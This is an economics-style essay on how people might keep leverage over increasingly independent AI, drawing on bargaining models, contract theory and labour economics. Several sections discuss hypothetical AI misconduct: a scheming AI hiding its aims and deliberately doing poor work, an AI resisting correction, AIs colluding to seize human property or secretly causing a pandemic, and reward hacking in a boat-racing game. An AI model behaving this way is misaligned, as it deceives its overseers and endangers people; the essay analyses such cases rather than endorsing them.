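Even if AI depends completely on an input, competition between suppliers may keep them from gaining anything from that dependence. Suppose an AI company would gain 90 from a new data centre and two towns have equally good sites. Each town needs at least 5 to make the disruption worthwhile. If one asks for 40, the other can ask for 39, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 5. If the second town needed 12 instead of 5, the first could get up to 12, which is still far less than half of the 90.

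In Mohseni's model, identical suppliers each get only their disagreement point. He concludes that leverage requires a *chokepoint*, an input that the AI cannot get elsewhere. Whoever controls the chips therefore has leverage, and other people benefit only if that group chooses to share.

Mohseni also calculates an example in which 5% of people control what the AI depends on. The AI gives human welfare a weight from 0, if it cares only about its own goal, to 1, if it cares only about people. The 5% stay above their pre-AI level even at a weight of 0 until θ passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs a weight of 0.81 to stay above its pre-AI level when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. This gap depends on his assumptions that the rest bargain more weakly and lose more if talks fail. If they matched the 5% in both respects, a weight of 0 would be enough for them at θ = 0.5.

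The two towns could solve their problem by agreeing on a joint price, and countries that host data centres could do the same. A national government can also act for many suppliers at once by requiring a permit. Each arrangement moves leverage to a council or ministry, so the public has to be able to hold that body to account. Mohseni notes that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. A government that earned most of its revenue from a few data centres might also be less accountable, even if it had used its control over permits to get excellent terms.

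### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, people who can't do enough damage stay above their pre-AI level only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much it would have to care.

His model gives the AI a payoff of (1 − α) times its own goal output plus α times the human payoff, where α is the weight it puts on people. Suppose people need a share x of the resources to be as well off as before AI, when their payoff was about 0.63. Leaving them that share costs the AI κx of goal output, where κ is its capability. The AI would accept this only if

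α × 0.63 ≥ (1 − α) × κx

which rearranges to

α ≥ κx ÷ (κx + 0.63)

If people need a fifth of the resources, α must be at least 0.76 at a capability of 10 and 0.97 at a capability of 100, whatever the bargaining rule. This minimum approaches 1 as capability rises, because a more capable AI gives up more of what it wants for each unit of land or energy it leaves to people.

That conclusion depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. He assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit relative to the value people get from them. If the value of the AI's goal output didn't grow with its capability, the minimum in this example could stay at 0.24. When Mohseni solved the model for his 16,384 combinations of parameters, about 42% required a weight of 0.9 or more under insatiable goals, and none did when the value of the AI's goal was independent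 of its capability.

Better technology for people could also keep the minimum from rising. If capability grew from 10 to 100 while the share people needed fell from 0.2 to 0.02, κx would stay at 2 and the minimum at 0.76. Mohseni thinks there is a limit to how far that share can fall, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

The figures also depend on the units, because the model doesn't determine how much goal output equals one unit of human welfare. Measuring welfare in units a tenth as large would change the 0.63 to 6.3 and lower the minimum at a capability of 10 from 0.76 to 0.24, without changing the AI's behaviour. A weight of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean that an AI has to be "97% aligned" in any everyday sense. The more meaningful result is that the minimum approaches 1 in any fixed units if goals are insatiable.

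Mohseni has a separate result for people who value being able to correct an AI, as well as having enough to live on. Suppose the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and no increase in wealth could make up for losing that ability completely. People then stay above their pre-AI level only if

α ≥ ρg ÷ (ρg + c)

Here c is the weight people put on control, ρ is how likely they are to use full control to correct the AI, and g is the value of the AI's goal, which is at most 1. If c = 0.5 and g = 1, the minimum is 0.17 when ρ = 0.1 and 0.67 when ρ = 1. An AI has more reason to resist correction if people are likely to correct it, so more effective control requires an AI that cares more about people.

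This second minimum doesn't grow with capability and applies even if the AI's goal is limited, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes control can permanently replace alignment. People can impose control on an unwilling AI while they still have leverage, but after that they keep control only if the AI accepts it. Keeping control is therefore easier to defend as a way to gain time for alignment research than as a permanent arrangement.

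### Promises to an early AI system

People's promises may also be hard to believe. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical case of this, set in March 2028. It involves a "schemer", an AI that hides its real aims from its developers. The AI would like to seize power but knows it is too weak, and its developer is preparing a much stronger successor.

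This AI could show its developers where it has deliberately done poor work, or help them make its successor safer. It may also fear the successor, which could have different aims. In return for this help, people could promise it money or computing power later. But the AI will lose its leverage when the successor arrives, and it can't take back a confession. It is then in the position of Vernon's mining company, and the people who made the promise are in the position of the host country.

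Such a deal might fail because it offers too little to both sides, because the AI doubts that people will pay, or because people doubt that the AI will deliver. These problems make one another worse. Suppose the AI would accept 60 if payment were certain, and people would pay 100 if delivery were certain. If each side thinks the other has a 70% chance of keeping its word, the AI will want at least 60 ÷ 0.7, or about 86, but people will pay at most 70, so no price suits both. If the AI would accept 20 for certain payment, any price between about 29 and 70 would work, so a very valuable deal can survive some distrust.

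An AI has good reasons to distrust people's promises. Developers can train false beliefs into it or invent an offer to test it. Current law doesn't let it own property or sue, so people could take back its money. An AI company also can't commit a government, let alone future generations, to giving an AI part of the world's resources. People have reasons to doubt the AI's promises too, because the same AI may behave differently from one conversation to the next. They might need years to find out whether its research was honest, and they can't easily verify a promise never to seize power.

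Supporters of these deals reply that the two sides need little trust if they complete the exchange quickly. The AI could reveal a dangerous ability it had been hiding. People could check this almost at once and immediately give the AI something it can use up, such as computing time. The AI would still need to believe the offer was real, but neither side would depend on what the other did years later.

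This reply is convincing when people pay an AI for evidence of hidden aims or for work that is easy to check. It is much weaker when they pay for lasting restraint, which is probably what they would most like to buy. An AI that wants influence over the distant future may also have little use for a payment it has to spend today, and people might not want to give it one it could save or invest.

Such a deal could also work with an AI that has no feelings. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood, told Transformer (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*) that what matters is whether AI systems respond to the incentives people offer. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, so that they prefer, for instance, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI would often choose a modest payment over a rebellion that would probably fail.

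But a risk-averse AI also dislikes the risk that people won't pay. Suppose it values any sum of money at the square root of the amount. It values a certain $40 at 6.3 and the gamble at 5, so it takes the $40. If it thinks it has only a 70% chance of receiving the $40, it values the offer at 4.4 and prefers the gamble. It will accept the offer only if it thinks the chance of being paid is at least 79%.

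Like any other investor, an early AI could protect itself by revealing what it knows in instalments, with a payment for each. But both sides know roughly when its successor will arrive, and instalment deals tend to break down when the end date is known. The developer's best reason to pay after that date may be that it wants to make deals with the successor too. The successor can judge people's offers by how they treated the earlier AI, provided that it knows and believes the record and that people still have something it wants.

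## The case that people will keep enough leverage, or will not need it

People who want to fix terms early and people who want to keep control mostly expect AI to eventually need little or nothing from people. Some economists doubt this because they think even very capable AI systems would gain by leaving some work to people. Others accept it but expect people to live well on what they own, protected by law or by the AI's lack of interest in them. If either group is right, people have less reason to hurry into a bargain.

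### Comparative advantage when computing is scarce

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. He still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs, because the computing power to run AI will always be limited.

Smith's essay gives the example of a one-hour medical appointment. An AI doctor running on one gigaflop of computing power produces $1,000 of value in that hour, and a human doctor produces $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. If only one gigaflop is available, the options are:

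| Use of the computing power | Human doctor | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Idle | $1,000 |
| Engineering | Idle | $2,000 |
| Engineering | Sees the patient | $2,200 |

Suppose a human doctor produces $200 of value, and an AI using one gigaflop of computing power can do five times as much of the same work. Replacing her would take a fifth of a gigaflop, which could otherwise earn $400 in engineering, so an employer is better off paying her up to $200 and using the AI for engineering. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, meaning that each producer does the work for which it gives up the least.

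Smith argues that more computing power wouldn't end this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. He expects that if income per person reached $10 million, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

In this example, the AI's independence (θ) is 2,000 ÷ 2,200, or about 0.91. If the doctor had to bargain with a single owner of all the computing power and they split the surplus equally, she would get $100. Mohseni agrees that comparative advantage keeps θ below 1, but this isn't enough if 1 − θ is smaller than the share of resources people need. A doctor who competes with a million others might get much less than $100.

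Smith himself describes an important exception. Only AI needs computing power, but both AI and people need energy. Suppose the doctor earns $200 an hour, and an AI company would pay $250 for the energy and land that support her for that hour. She can't outbid the company, even though her work is still useful. Smith compares this to what happened to horses. They kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the urban land and human labour they needed became more valuable in other uses.

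In 2024 he thought governments would probably prevent this, and that the rising cost of chip factories was likely to limit AI before energy did. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he emphasized the exception much more. He warned that AI could "gobble up all the land and energy", and called for laws to limit how much data centres can use.

Critics reply that people could remain useful without earning enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone earns. The number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine the number of jobs either. This objection is sound, and Smith largely concedes it in his exception. A $200 wage may not cover food, housing and electricity if AI pushes up their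 prices.

### New tasks for people

Smith is also hopeful because the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, although machines had taken over many tasks in the meantime. People moved into new kinds of work, such as digital marketing.

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) explains how this could continue. When machines take over a task, human labour becomes cheaper, which makes further automation less profitable and encourages firms to create new tasks for people. Under certain conditions, automation and the creation of new tasks keep pace with each other, and θ might never get close to 1.

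Restrepo (2025), one of the two economists, has since examined a future in which this no longer works. He assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that AI can do any valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. His model covers every kind of productive work, so AI could also do any new task that firms created for people.

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. He proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. It may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, but only because that work pays too little to justify the computing power. In both cases, a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace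 them.

If all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Workers earn AH in total, however large Q becomes. Their share of output is H ÷ (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. This share equals 1 − θ, because the economy could produce AQ without people. Growth therefore exactly offsets the decline in people's share, leaving their total wages unchanged.

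Restrepo's figures for computing power suggest how far away this could be. At the low end of the estimates he cites, a human brain performs 10^16 operations a second, so 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10^25. He puts the capacity of all computers at about 10^21. By this measure, computing power would have to grow about eight-million-fold before labour's share fell to 1%. Better software would bring that point closer by reducing the computing power needed to replace a person.

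Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, for their old wages. If those wages were higher than what they had been adding to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, so in an efficient economy they would already have moved. Average wages in the AI economy must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

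The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, since it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI could help expand these supplies. Even if it didn't, the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. Landowners would benefit, but a tenant could end up with lower wages and higher rent.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers would move from partial to full automation and might end up worse off. The owners of AI could also gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they contribute.

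The three economists give some reasons to expect people to keep a role for a long time. Machines often cost more than people even for work they can do. They cite a 2024 estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that, even if automation costs halved every year, it would remain worthwhile for decades to employ people for tasks that computer vision could already perform. They also doubt that computing power could replace athletes, because spectators care about human effort. Restrepo, by contrast, thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch in work such as therapy. People still keep horses for pleasure, though far fewer than they once kept for work. Demand for human effort and a human touch may well last too, but it doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone.

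### Law that AI systems need for themselves

In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, so people who own some of it could be rich without working. Their wealth would depend on AI systems, or whoever controls them, respecting that ownership. Hanson (2009) argues in *Prefer Law To Values* that advanced robots would have their own reasons to respect it.

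Hanson compares living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner with few skills to sell cares less about the residents' values than about whether they will rob him. Hanson argues that if the robots keep peace with people through the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income". His later post *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people have long used trade, contracts and treaties to live in peace with strangers.

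Hanson's argument doesn't require people to be useful, which is its main advantage over the arguments about jobs. Its weakness is that it assumes one law would cover everyone. AI systems could need a rule against robbing one another without needing one against robbing people. Many human societies protected their own members' property while taking land from outsiders. A weaker AI system might defend people's rights for fear of losing its own next, but the line between people and AI systems would be unusually clear, so it might have less reason to fear that.

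The property and contract rights that Goldstein suggests for AI systems would also rely on law. He and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue for them in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports this idea with the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Deception may be its only way to get them if it can't legally own anything, but if it can earn money and buy them, it risks losing that opportunity by committing a crime. Barnett limits the example to an AI of roughly human ability and thinks people should combine such rights with some control over AI.

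A commenter on Hanson's post replied that such an AI would still break the law whenever the expected gain was large enough. For example, an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic might accept a 40% chance of getting caught. The commenter also argued that AI systems good at cooperating could agree to take everything people own. This would be a problem for Hanson's argument, because a shared law among AI systems might make such an agreement easier to reach.

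The incentive to keep trading also shrinks as θ rises. Suppose an AI and people produce 100 a year together and split the surplus equally, so that the AI gains 50(1 − θ) a year from trade. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth

50(1 − θ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 500(1 − θ)

If the AI could instead seize property worth 100 and lose the trade forever, it would keep trading only while θ was at most 0.8. If joint output rose to 1,000 while the property was still worth 100, that limit would rise to 0.98, but no amount of growth would keep the AI trading once θ reached 1. Mohseni says that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

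### Why a selfish superintelligence might not take everything

Even an AI that no law could restrain might leave people something. Economist Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) models an AI that is too powerful for any government to punish, places no value on human welfare, and wants zinc, which people own. Thompson then considers three things besides punishment that might protect people.

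The first is that people might be able to leave. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The local AI gets S in the year it steals and a smaller amount s in every later year. It could instead "skim", which means taking a moderate amount T every year and leaving people enough that they stay. If δ is its discount factor, it skims when

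T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 0.5.

Even if people can't leave, the AI may limit what it takes from them because it profits from their future output. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in his subjects' prosperity will tax them rather than plunder them. People who have lost everything produce less, so s is again low and the condition stays the same. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but it might be impatient if it expects its developer to replace it or a rival to overtake it.

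In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. It gets E from the delayed trade, worth βE today, or I from ignoring people and doing something else. It therefore pays if

βE ≥ I

where β, like δ, measures its patience. If E = 50 and I = 40, β must be at least 0.8. People avoid hold-up here by refusing to invest until they have been paid. However, the game ends when they deliver the zinc, so the model doesn't consider whether the AI might then take its payment back.

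All three protections depend on human output being worth something to the AI. Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, meaning that the AI gains more each year by leaving people productive than by taking over everything they have. An AI that could run the mines itself would earn more after a seizure, so s would rise. With S = 100 and T = 60, the results are:

| What the AI gets each year after taking everything (s) | Least patience at which it holds back (δ) |
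|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 60 or more | It never holds back |

Once s reaches T, even a very patient AI takes everything, just as a patient host state would seize a mine it could run alone. Thompson justifies the assumption by comparative advantage, since an AI might have more valuable work to do than mining zinc. Smith's exception for energy and land therefore applies to his model too.

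The right to leave also loses its value if no rival wants the people who leave. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder, but he doesn't show that it would. Mohseni examines the case where several AI systems bid for people's cooperation. The bidding raises people's share to 1 − θ, the point at which the winner would do just as well without them. If the parties would otherwise split the surplus equally, competition doubles what people get. At θ = 0.9 they receive 10 out of 100 instead of 5, but at θ = 0.99 they receive only 1 instead of 0.5. Copies of the same model also might not bid against each other.

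Once E falls below I, trading on credit fails because no amount of patience can make the trade worthwhile. The AI then ignores people, who keep producing for themselves if they still have the land and energy.

Thompson treats a self-sufficient AI as a separate case. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but could do great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution. He also thinks people might pay it to stop. But they would need to offer something it wanted, which its self-sufficiency could make difficult.

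Even if Thompson's assumptions hold, people could be much worse off than before AI. He accepts that the AI might enslave people and give them food, healthcare and education only to the extent that this raised their output. His model is a reasonable argument that indifference and great power don't by themselves lead to extinction, but it gives little reason to hope that people will do well.

### An AI that needs nothing from people

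Barnett argues, according to Mohseni, that an AI that no longer needs people may also have less reason to harm them. If its goals are limited, it may achieve them without affecting what people own. Mohseni agrees that people who care only about their consumption would probably be safe from such an AI.

The danger is that the AI might compete with people for land, energy and materials. It could outbid them without attacking anyone. Smith gives two examples. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Cash crops are also thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions. In both cases, distant buyers could outbid local people for essentials.

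An AI might give up very little by leaving people alone. Suppose it controls 1,000 units of resources and people have 1. Taking that unit would increase its resources by only 0.1%. An AI that needed only 500 units would have no reason to take it, but one that always wanted more would take it unless it would lose more than it gained by doing so.

People might therefore be able to protect themselves with quite a small threat, as long as they need little. A threat of fixed size weakens as an AI becomes more productive. But it would remain as effective if the AI grew by finding resources elsewhere, such as in space, because the unit of resources people held would be worth no more to the AI than before.

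A partner kept only because it is useful can be lost once something else does its job. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and other essentials. Mohseni cites the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the essential work the mitochondrion had done. The comparison with people and AI isn't exact, since a mitochondrion can't live outside its cell, while people could live without AI if they kept enough land and energy.

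### The facts that divide the positions

Much of the disagreement is about what will limit the growth of AI. If the limit is chips, which people don't need to live, comparative advantage could support good wages for a long time. If it is energy or land, which people also need, growth in AI could make people poorer even while they still had work to offer. The limit may also shift from chips to electricity as companies build more chip factories.

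The hopeful view of jobs also assumes that AI will keep depending on people to some extent, because new tasks appear or some work remains cheaper for people to do. Those who want early terms or lasting control expect θ to get close to 1. Measures of how much AI still depends on people could help settle this disagreement, but a low θ today wouldn't show that it will stay low.

Hanson and Barnett could be right even at θ = 1. Hanson's argument depends on AI systems extending their own law to people, and the one Mohseni attributes to Barnett depends on AI systems having goals that are limited or easy to satisfy elsewhere. Both assumptions are hard to test while people can still punish or switch off most AI systems, because an AI that respects property today might do so only under that threat.

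Despite these differences, Smith's and Hanson's proposals would both work best as terms that people set early. Smith wants legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use, and Hanson wants people to create and preserve a law that robots will share. Governments could establish either much more easily while they can still enforce it.

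## The case for waiting until more is known

A law limiting how much land and energy data centres can use, as Smith proposes, would protect people from one kind of shortage but would help very little if fresh water later became the scarce resource. People who would rather wait think most terms written now would have this fault. They accept that leverage may fall but worry about being bound to a mistake.

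The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a mild example of what worries people who favor waiting. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, points out that it repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the Moon mattered most, although the other bodies in the solar system have vastly more resources. It is also still unclear which private uses of those resources would break the treaty. Governments agreed on it seven years after Eisenhower told them that barriers to agreement were low. The treaty was probably easier to sign because they didn't know what space would be good for, but that ignorance probably also made it harder to word well.

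### Why early terms miss the cases that matter

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to the objectives that developers give AI systems. Developers often train a system with a *reward function*, a rule that scores the system's behavior. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets without finishing the race. Like an incomplete contract, the reward function covered points but left out finishing the race.

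Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such gaps "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers, like the parties to a contract, cannot foresee every situation. But contracting parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or have a court fill the gaps. An AI developer has a similar choice between releasing a system with today's reward function and waiting until it can write a better one.

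A badly chosen guarantee can do harm even if the other side keeps it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom give the example of a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The school gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, if people persuaded AI companies to keep a minimum number of human employees, the companies could comply by creating badly paid jobs with no influence, when the people who asked for the guarantee had mainly wanted income and a say in decisions. Mohseni has a related result about AI systems that care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare. Their care counts for less in the bargain than it appears to.

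The first terms are also the starting point for negotiating any later ones, so correcting a mistake in them can require large concessions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may have to "buy out" a powerful AI system by offering it something to give up its original objective for a better one. A government that had promised a company thirty years of free access to public data would have the same problem if it wanted to change the deal.

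Gaps in an agreement are a weaker reason for delay if someone trustworthy can fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention the vase in her path. She walks around the vase because she knows she could lose money or her reputation if she broke it. A robot with the equivalent reward function ignores the vase. People could therefore sign a broad agreement with an AI company early and rely on courts for the details. With an AI system that had its own aims, this would work only if the system accepted the court's interpretation. Moorhouse's proposal to let a court or an agreed AI model void misjudged deals would likewise depend on the system accepting the ruling.

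### How contracts shape what people feel entitled to

Leaving terms open also has a drawback. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that a contract determines what each side feels entitled to. A party that gets less feels aggrieved and performs worse, which they call *shading*. Courts can't prevent shading because they can enforce only the letter of a contract, not its spirit. If a caterer quarrels with the family before a wedding, a judge can check that she served food, but not that she made the cake as well as she could have.

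Suppose a product costs the seller nothing and is worth 100 to the buyer. They have not agreed on a price, and by now neither can find another partner. The buyer feels entitled to pay nothing and the seller feels entitled to 100. If they settle on a price p, the buyer is aggrieved by p and the seller by 100 − p, which adds up to

p + (100 − p) = 100

If each unit of grievance leads to shading that costs the other side φ, the two sides lose 100φ in total, whatever the price, or 20 if φ = 0.2. They could have avoided this loss by fixing a price while each still had other partners to choose from, because neither would then have expected a better price.

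But a fixed price may not suit what happens later. Hart and Moore give an example with three possible situations:

| Situation | Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Prices that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0 to 9 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 10 to 20 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0 to 20 |

No single price works in both A and B. A fixed price of 9 rules out trade in B, which would have been worth 10. If the contract instead lets the buyer choose any price from 9 to 10, they can trade in all three situations. In C, however, the buyer pays 9 and the seller feels entitled to 10, so shading costs them φ. The fixed price of 9 is better than the range only if

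φ × (probability of C) > 10 × (probability of B)

With φ = 0.2, C has to be more than fifty times as likely as B. So some flexibility is worth having unless surprises are very rare, as long as the range is narrow enough to leave little to argue about.

Hart and Moore also describe when it is best not to sign a contract in advance. A family planning a wedding in six months should fix the caterer's price now. If the wedding is five years away, market prices may move so far that one side would resent the old price. It would be better to use the going rate at the time, which neither side could reasonably object to.

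This is probably the best theoretical argument for waiting, but it requires a going rate. If many AI companies were still competing for data and permits in five years, people could compare their offers. If one company had pulled far ahead, the two sides would have no such benchmark and could dispute almost every term. People's shading would also do the company little harm if it no longer needed their work.

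### Testing rigid and flexible terms in the laboratory

Hart and Moore acknowledged that no existing experiment supported exactly what they assumed. In a paper also titled *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory with 328 students in Zurich, who played for money as buyers or sellers.

In each of 15 rounds, a computer put the players into random groups of two buyers and two sellers. Each buyer wanted one unit and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete. The product was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Normal quality had an 80% chance of costing the seller 20 and a 20% chance of costing 80. The players learned which only after signing. Low quality cost the seller 5 more than normal quality, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. Anyone who didn't trade received 10.

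The buyer first chose between a rigid and a flexible contract. For a rigid contract, an auction set the price, which started at 35 and rose until a seller accepted. This price was always too low for trade if the cost turned out to be 80. For a flexible contract, the auction set only the lowest possible price, and the buyer chose the actual price after learning the cost, up to a maximum of 140. If all the players had cared only about money, buyers would have earned an average of 93 with flexible contracts and 86 with rigid ones. The actual results were:

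| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was 20 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was 20 | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was 80 | no trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers delivered low quality far more often under flexible contracts, even though those contracts paid them more. Buyers chose the rigid contract half the time. Fehr and colleagues note that other values or probabilities could easily have made the flexible contract more profitable for buyers.

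Buyers' and sellers' profits add up to about 96 under either contract, so flexibility mainly moved money from buyers to sellers. The sellers were the weaker side because they had to compete for contracts. They seem to have done better under flexible terms because buyers paid more to avoid poor work. People whose cooperation still matters to AI companies might also gain from leaving some terms open, but only as long as the quality of their work matters.

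The pattern did not hold for everyone. Of the 68 sellers in the main version, 24 delivered low quality only under flexible contracts, as Hart and Moore's theory predicts. Another 27 never delivered low quality, which also fits the standard theory of selfish players, and 10 behaved in ways that clearly contradicted Hart and Moore.

In one variation of the experiment, Fehr and colleagues lowered the maximum price under flexible contracts from 140 to 95. The rate of normal quality rose from 70% to 95% when the cost was 80, and from 75% to 81% when it was 20. An agreement with narrow limits can thus leave room for adjustment while causing less resentment.

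The other variation replaced the auction with a random draw from the same distribution of prices. The rate of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%, and these contracts were no longer significantly more profitable for buyers. The rate was only 67% in an earlier experiment from Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, which had no competition and let buyers know the price before they chose the contract. Sellers accepted a low fixed price much more readily if a competitive market had set it. The same three economists' *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* found that the basic effect survives if the players can make informal agreements or renegotiate. The effect may help explain why people keep investing in the hold-up game that Hoppe and Schmitz ran.

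These results support flexible terms more than they support delay. Companies that compete for a permit today may accept its conditions as fair because competition set them, while people offered terms by a single dominant company later would have no reason to see them as fair. The experiments also involved only human players, so although a company's staff may well resent an agreement, an AI system might not.

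### Agreements that expire

An end date can keep a mistake in an early agreement from becoming permanent. MacAskill worries that advanced AI could enforce some commitments indefinitely, and thinks committing now to one particular vision of the future "would be a great mistake". He therefore suggests that major new laws and institutions lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years.

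MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a success. The member countries started under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

He recommends the same approach for decisions that nobody yet has the wisdom to make, such as what rights AI systems should have and how to use resources in space. It could also apply to governing a national or international project to build very advanced AI. If AI greatly speeds up change, 20 years could be far too long, so the end date could instead depend on how much computation AI systems had done. Such a clause would expire sooner if AI grew faster, and people's leverage would probably fall faster in that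 case too.

End dates are much safer for what people grant than for what they receive, because whoever needs the renewal has to ask for it. A company has to ask for a new licence to operate when its old one expires, but if its promise to share revenue expires, the public has to ask the company for another. Under the equal split, a promise made at θ = 0.2 could give people 40 out of 100, but they could expect only 5 from a new one negotiated at θ = 0.9.

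MacAskill also warns that the parties might spend huge resources competing for influence as the renewal date approaches. Moorhouse expects a similar race before a short-term agreement between the United States and China runs out.

### An invented example of when to sign

Choosing a date means trading off leverage against knowledge. Suppose people and an AI company can produce 100 together, and people can obtain 50(1 − θ) on paper. *Fit* is the fraction of this amount that benefits them, since badly written terms partly protect the wrong things. The values of θ and fit below are invented.

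| Year of signing | Independence (θ) | Share on paper | Fit | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 35 | 0.7 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 |

Year 1 is the best of these dates. In the first year, fit improves by 40% while the share on paper falls by only an eighth. In the second, fit improves by about a seventh and the share falls by more than a quarter. By year 4, people know almost exactly what to ask for but can get very little of it.

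If θ rises faster, the best date to sign is earlier. If θ had already reached 0.5 in year 1, terms signed then would be worth 17.5, so signing at once would be better. With the same improvement in fit, waiting until year 1 is worth it only if θ is still below about 0.43.

If the risk that the company will break its word is the same for every date, it doesn't change which date is best. With a 40% risk, the four values fall to 12, 14.7, 12 and 2.85, and year 1 is still the best. But the risk may well depend on the date. Terms from year 0 promise people more, so the company has more to gain by breaking them once it is strong. If terms signed in years 0, 1 and 2 had a 30%, 40% and 60% chance of surviving, they would be worth 6, 9.8 and 12, and people should wait until year 2. If people could set up good enforcement only at the start, the risk would instead favor signing early.

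Waiting also helps only if people learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party with private information about a case missing from a contract may avoid mentioning it, because doing so would reveal valuable information. AI companies will probably understand their own systems better than the public does. If fit rose only from 0.5 to 0.55 in the first year, terms signed in year 1 would be worth 19.25, slightly less than terms signed immediately.

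The example lets people sign only once, which favours waiting. Suppose they sign in year 0 and the terms stay in force until both sides agree to change them. The company gives up 40, but only 20 of this benefits people. By year 4, better terms could turn the same 40 into 38 for people, a possible gain of 18. If the two sides split the gain equally, people end up with

20 + 9 = 29

This is more than they could get by signing a first agreement in any of the four years, even though θ is now 0.9. An early agreement with poor terms can therefore be a valuable starting point for a better one. But this works only if the old terms still bind a company that could produce 90 alone and keeps only 60 under the agreement.

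### The next irreversible step as the deadline

Supporters of early terms can accept most of this and still object to the assumption that θ rises smoothly. In both models, leverage falls mainly when someone takes a step that is hard to reverse. The supplier's position is as good the day before it buys the equipment as it was a year earlier, and much worse the day after. Vernon's mining company loses leverage when it finishes the mine, and again when local engineers can run it. On this view, the deadline for agreeing on terms is the next such step, whenever it comes.

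For a government, the step may be approving a data centre, and for employees it may be letting their employer record how they work. For humanity as a whole, Mohseni puts it at the point after which people can no longer halt the transition to AI that doesn't need them. A government with no application to consider can study the question for another year, but one that plans to approve a large data centre next month should settle the terms first, however little it knows.

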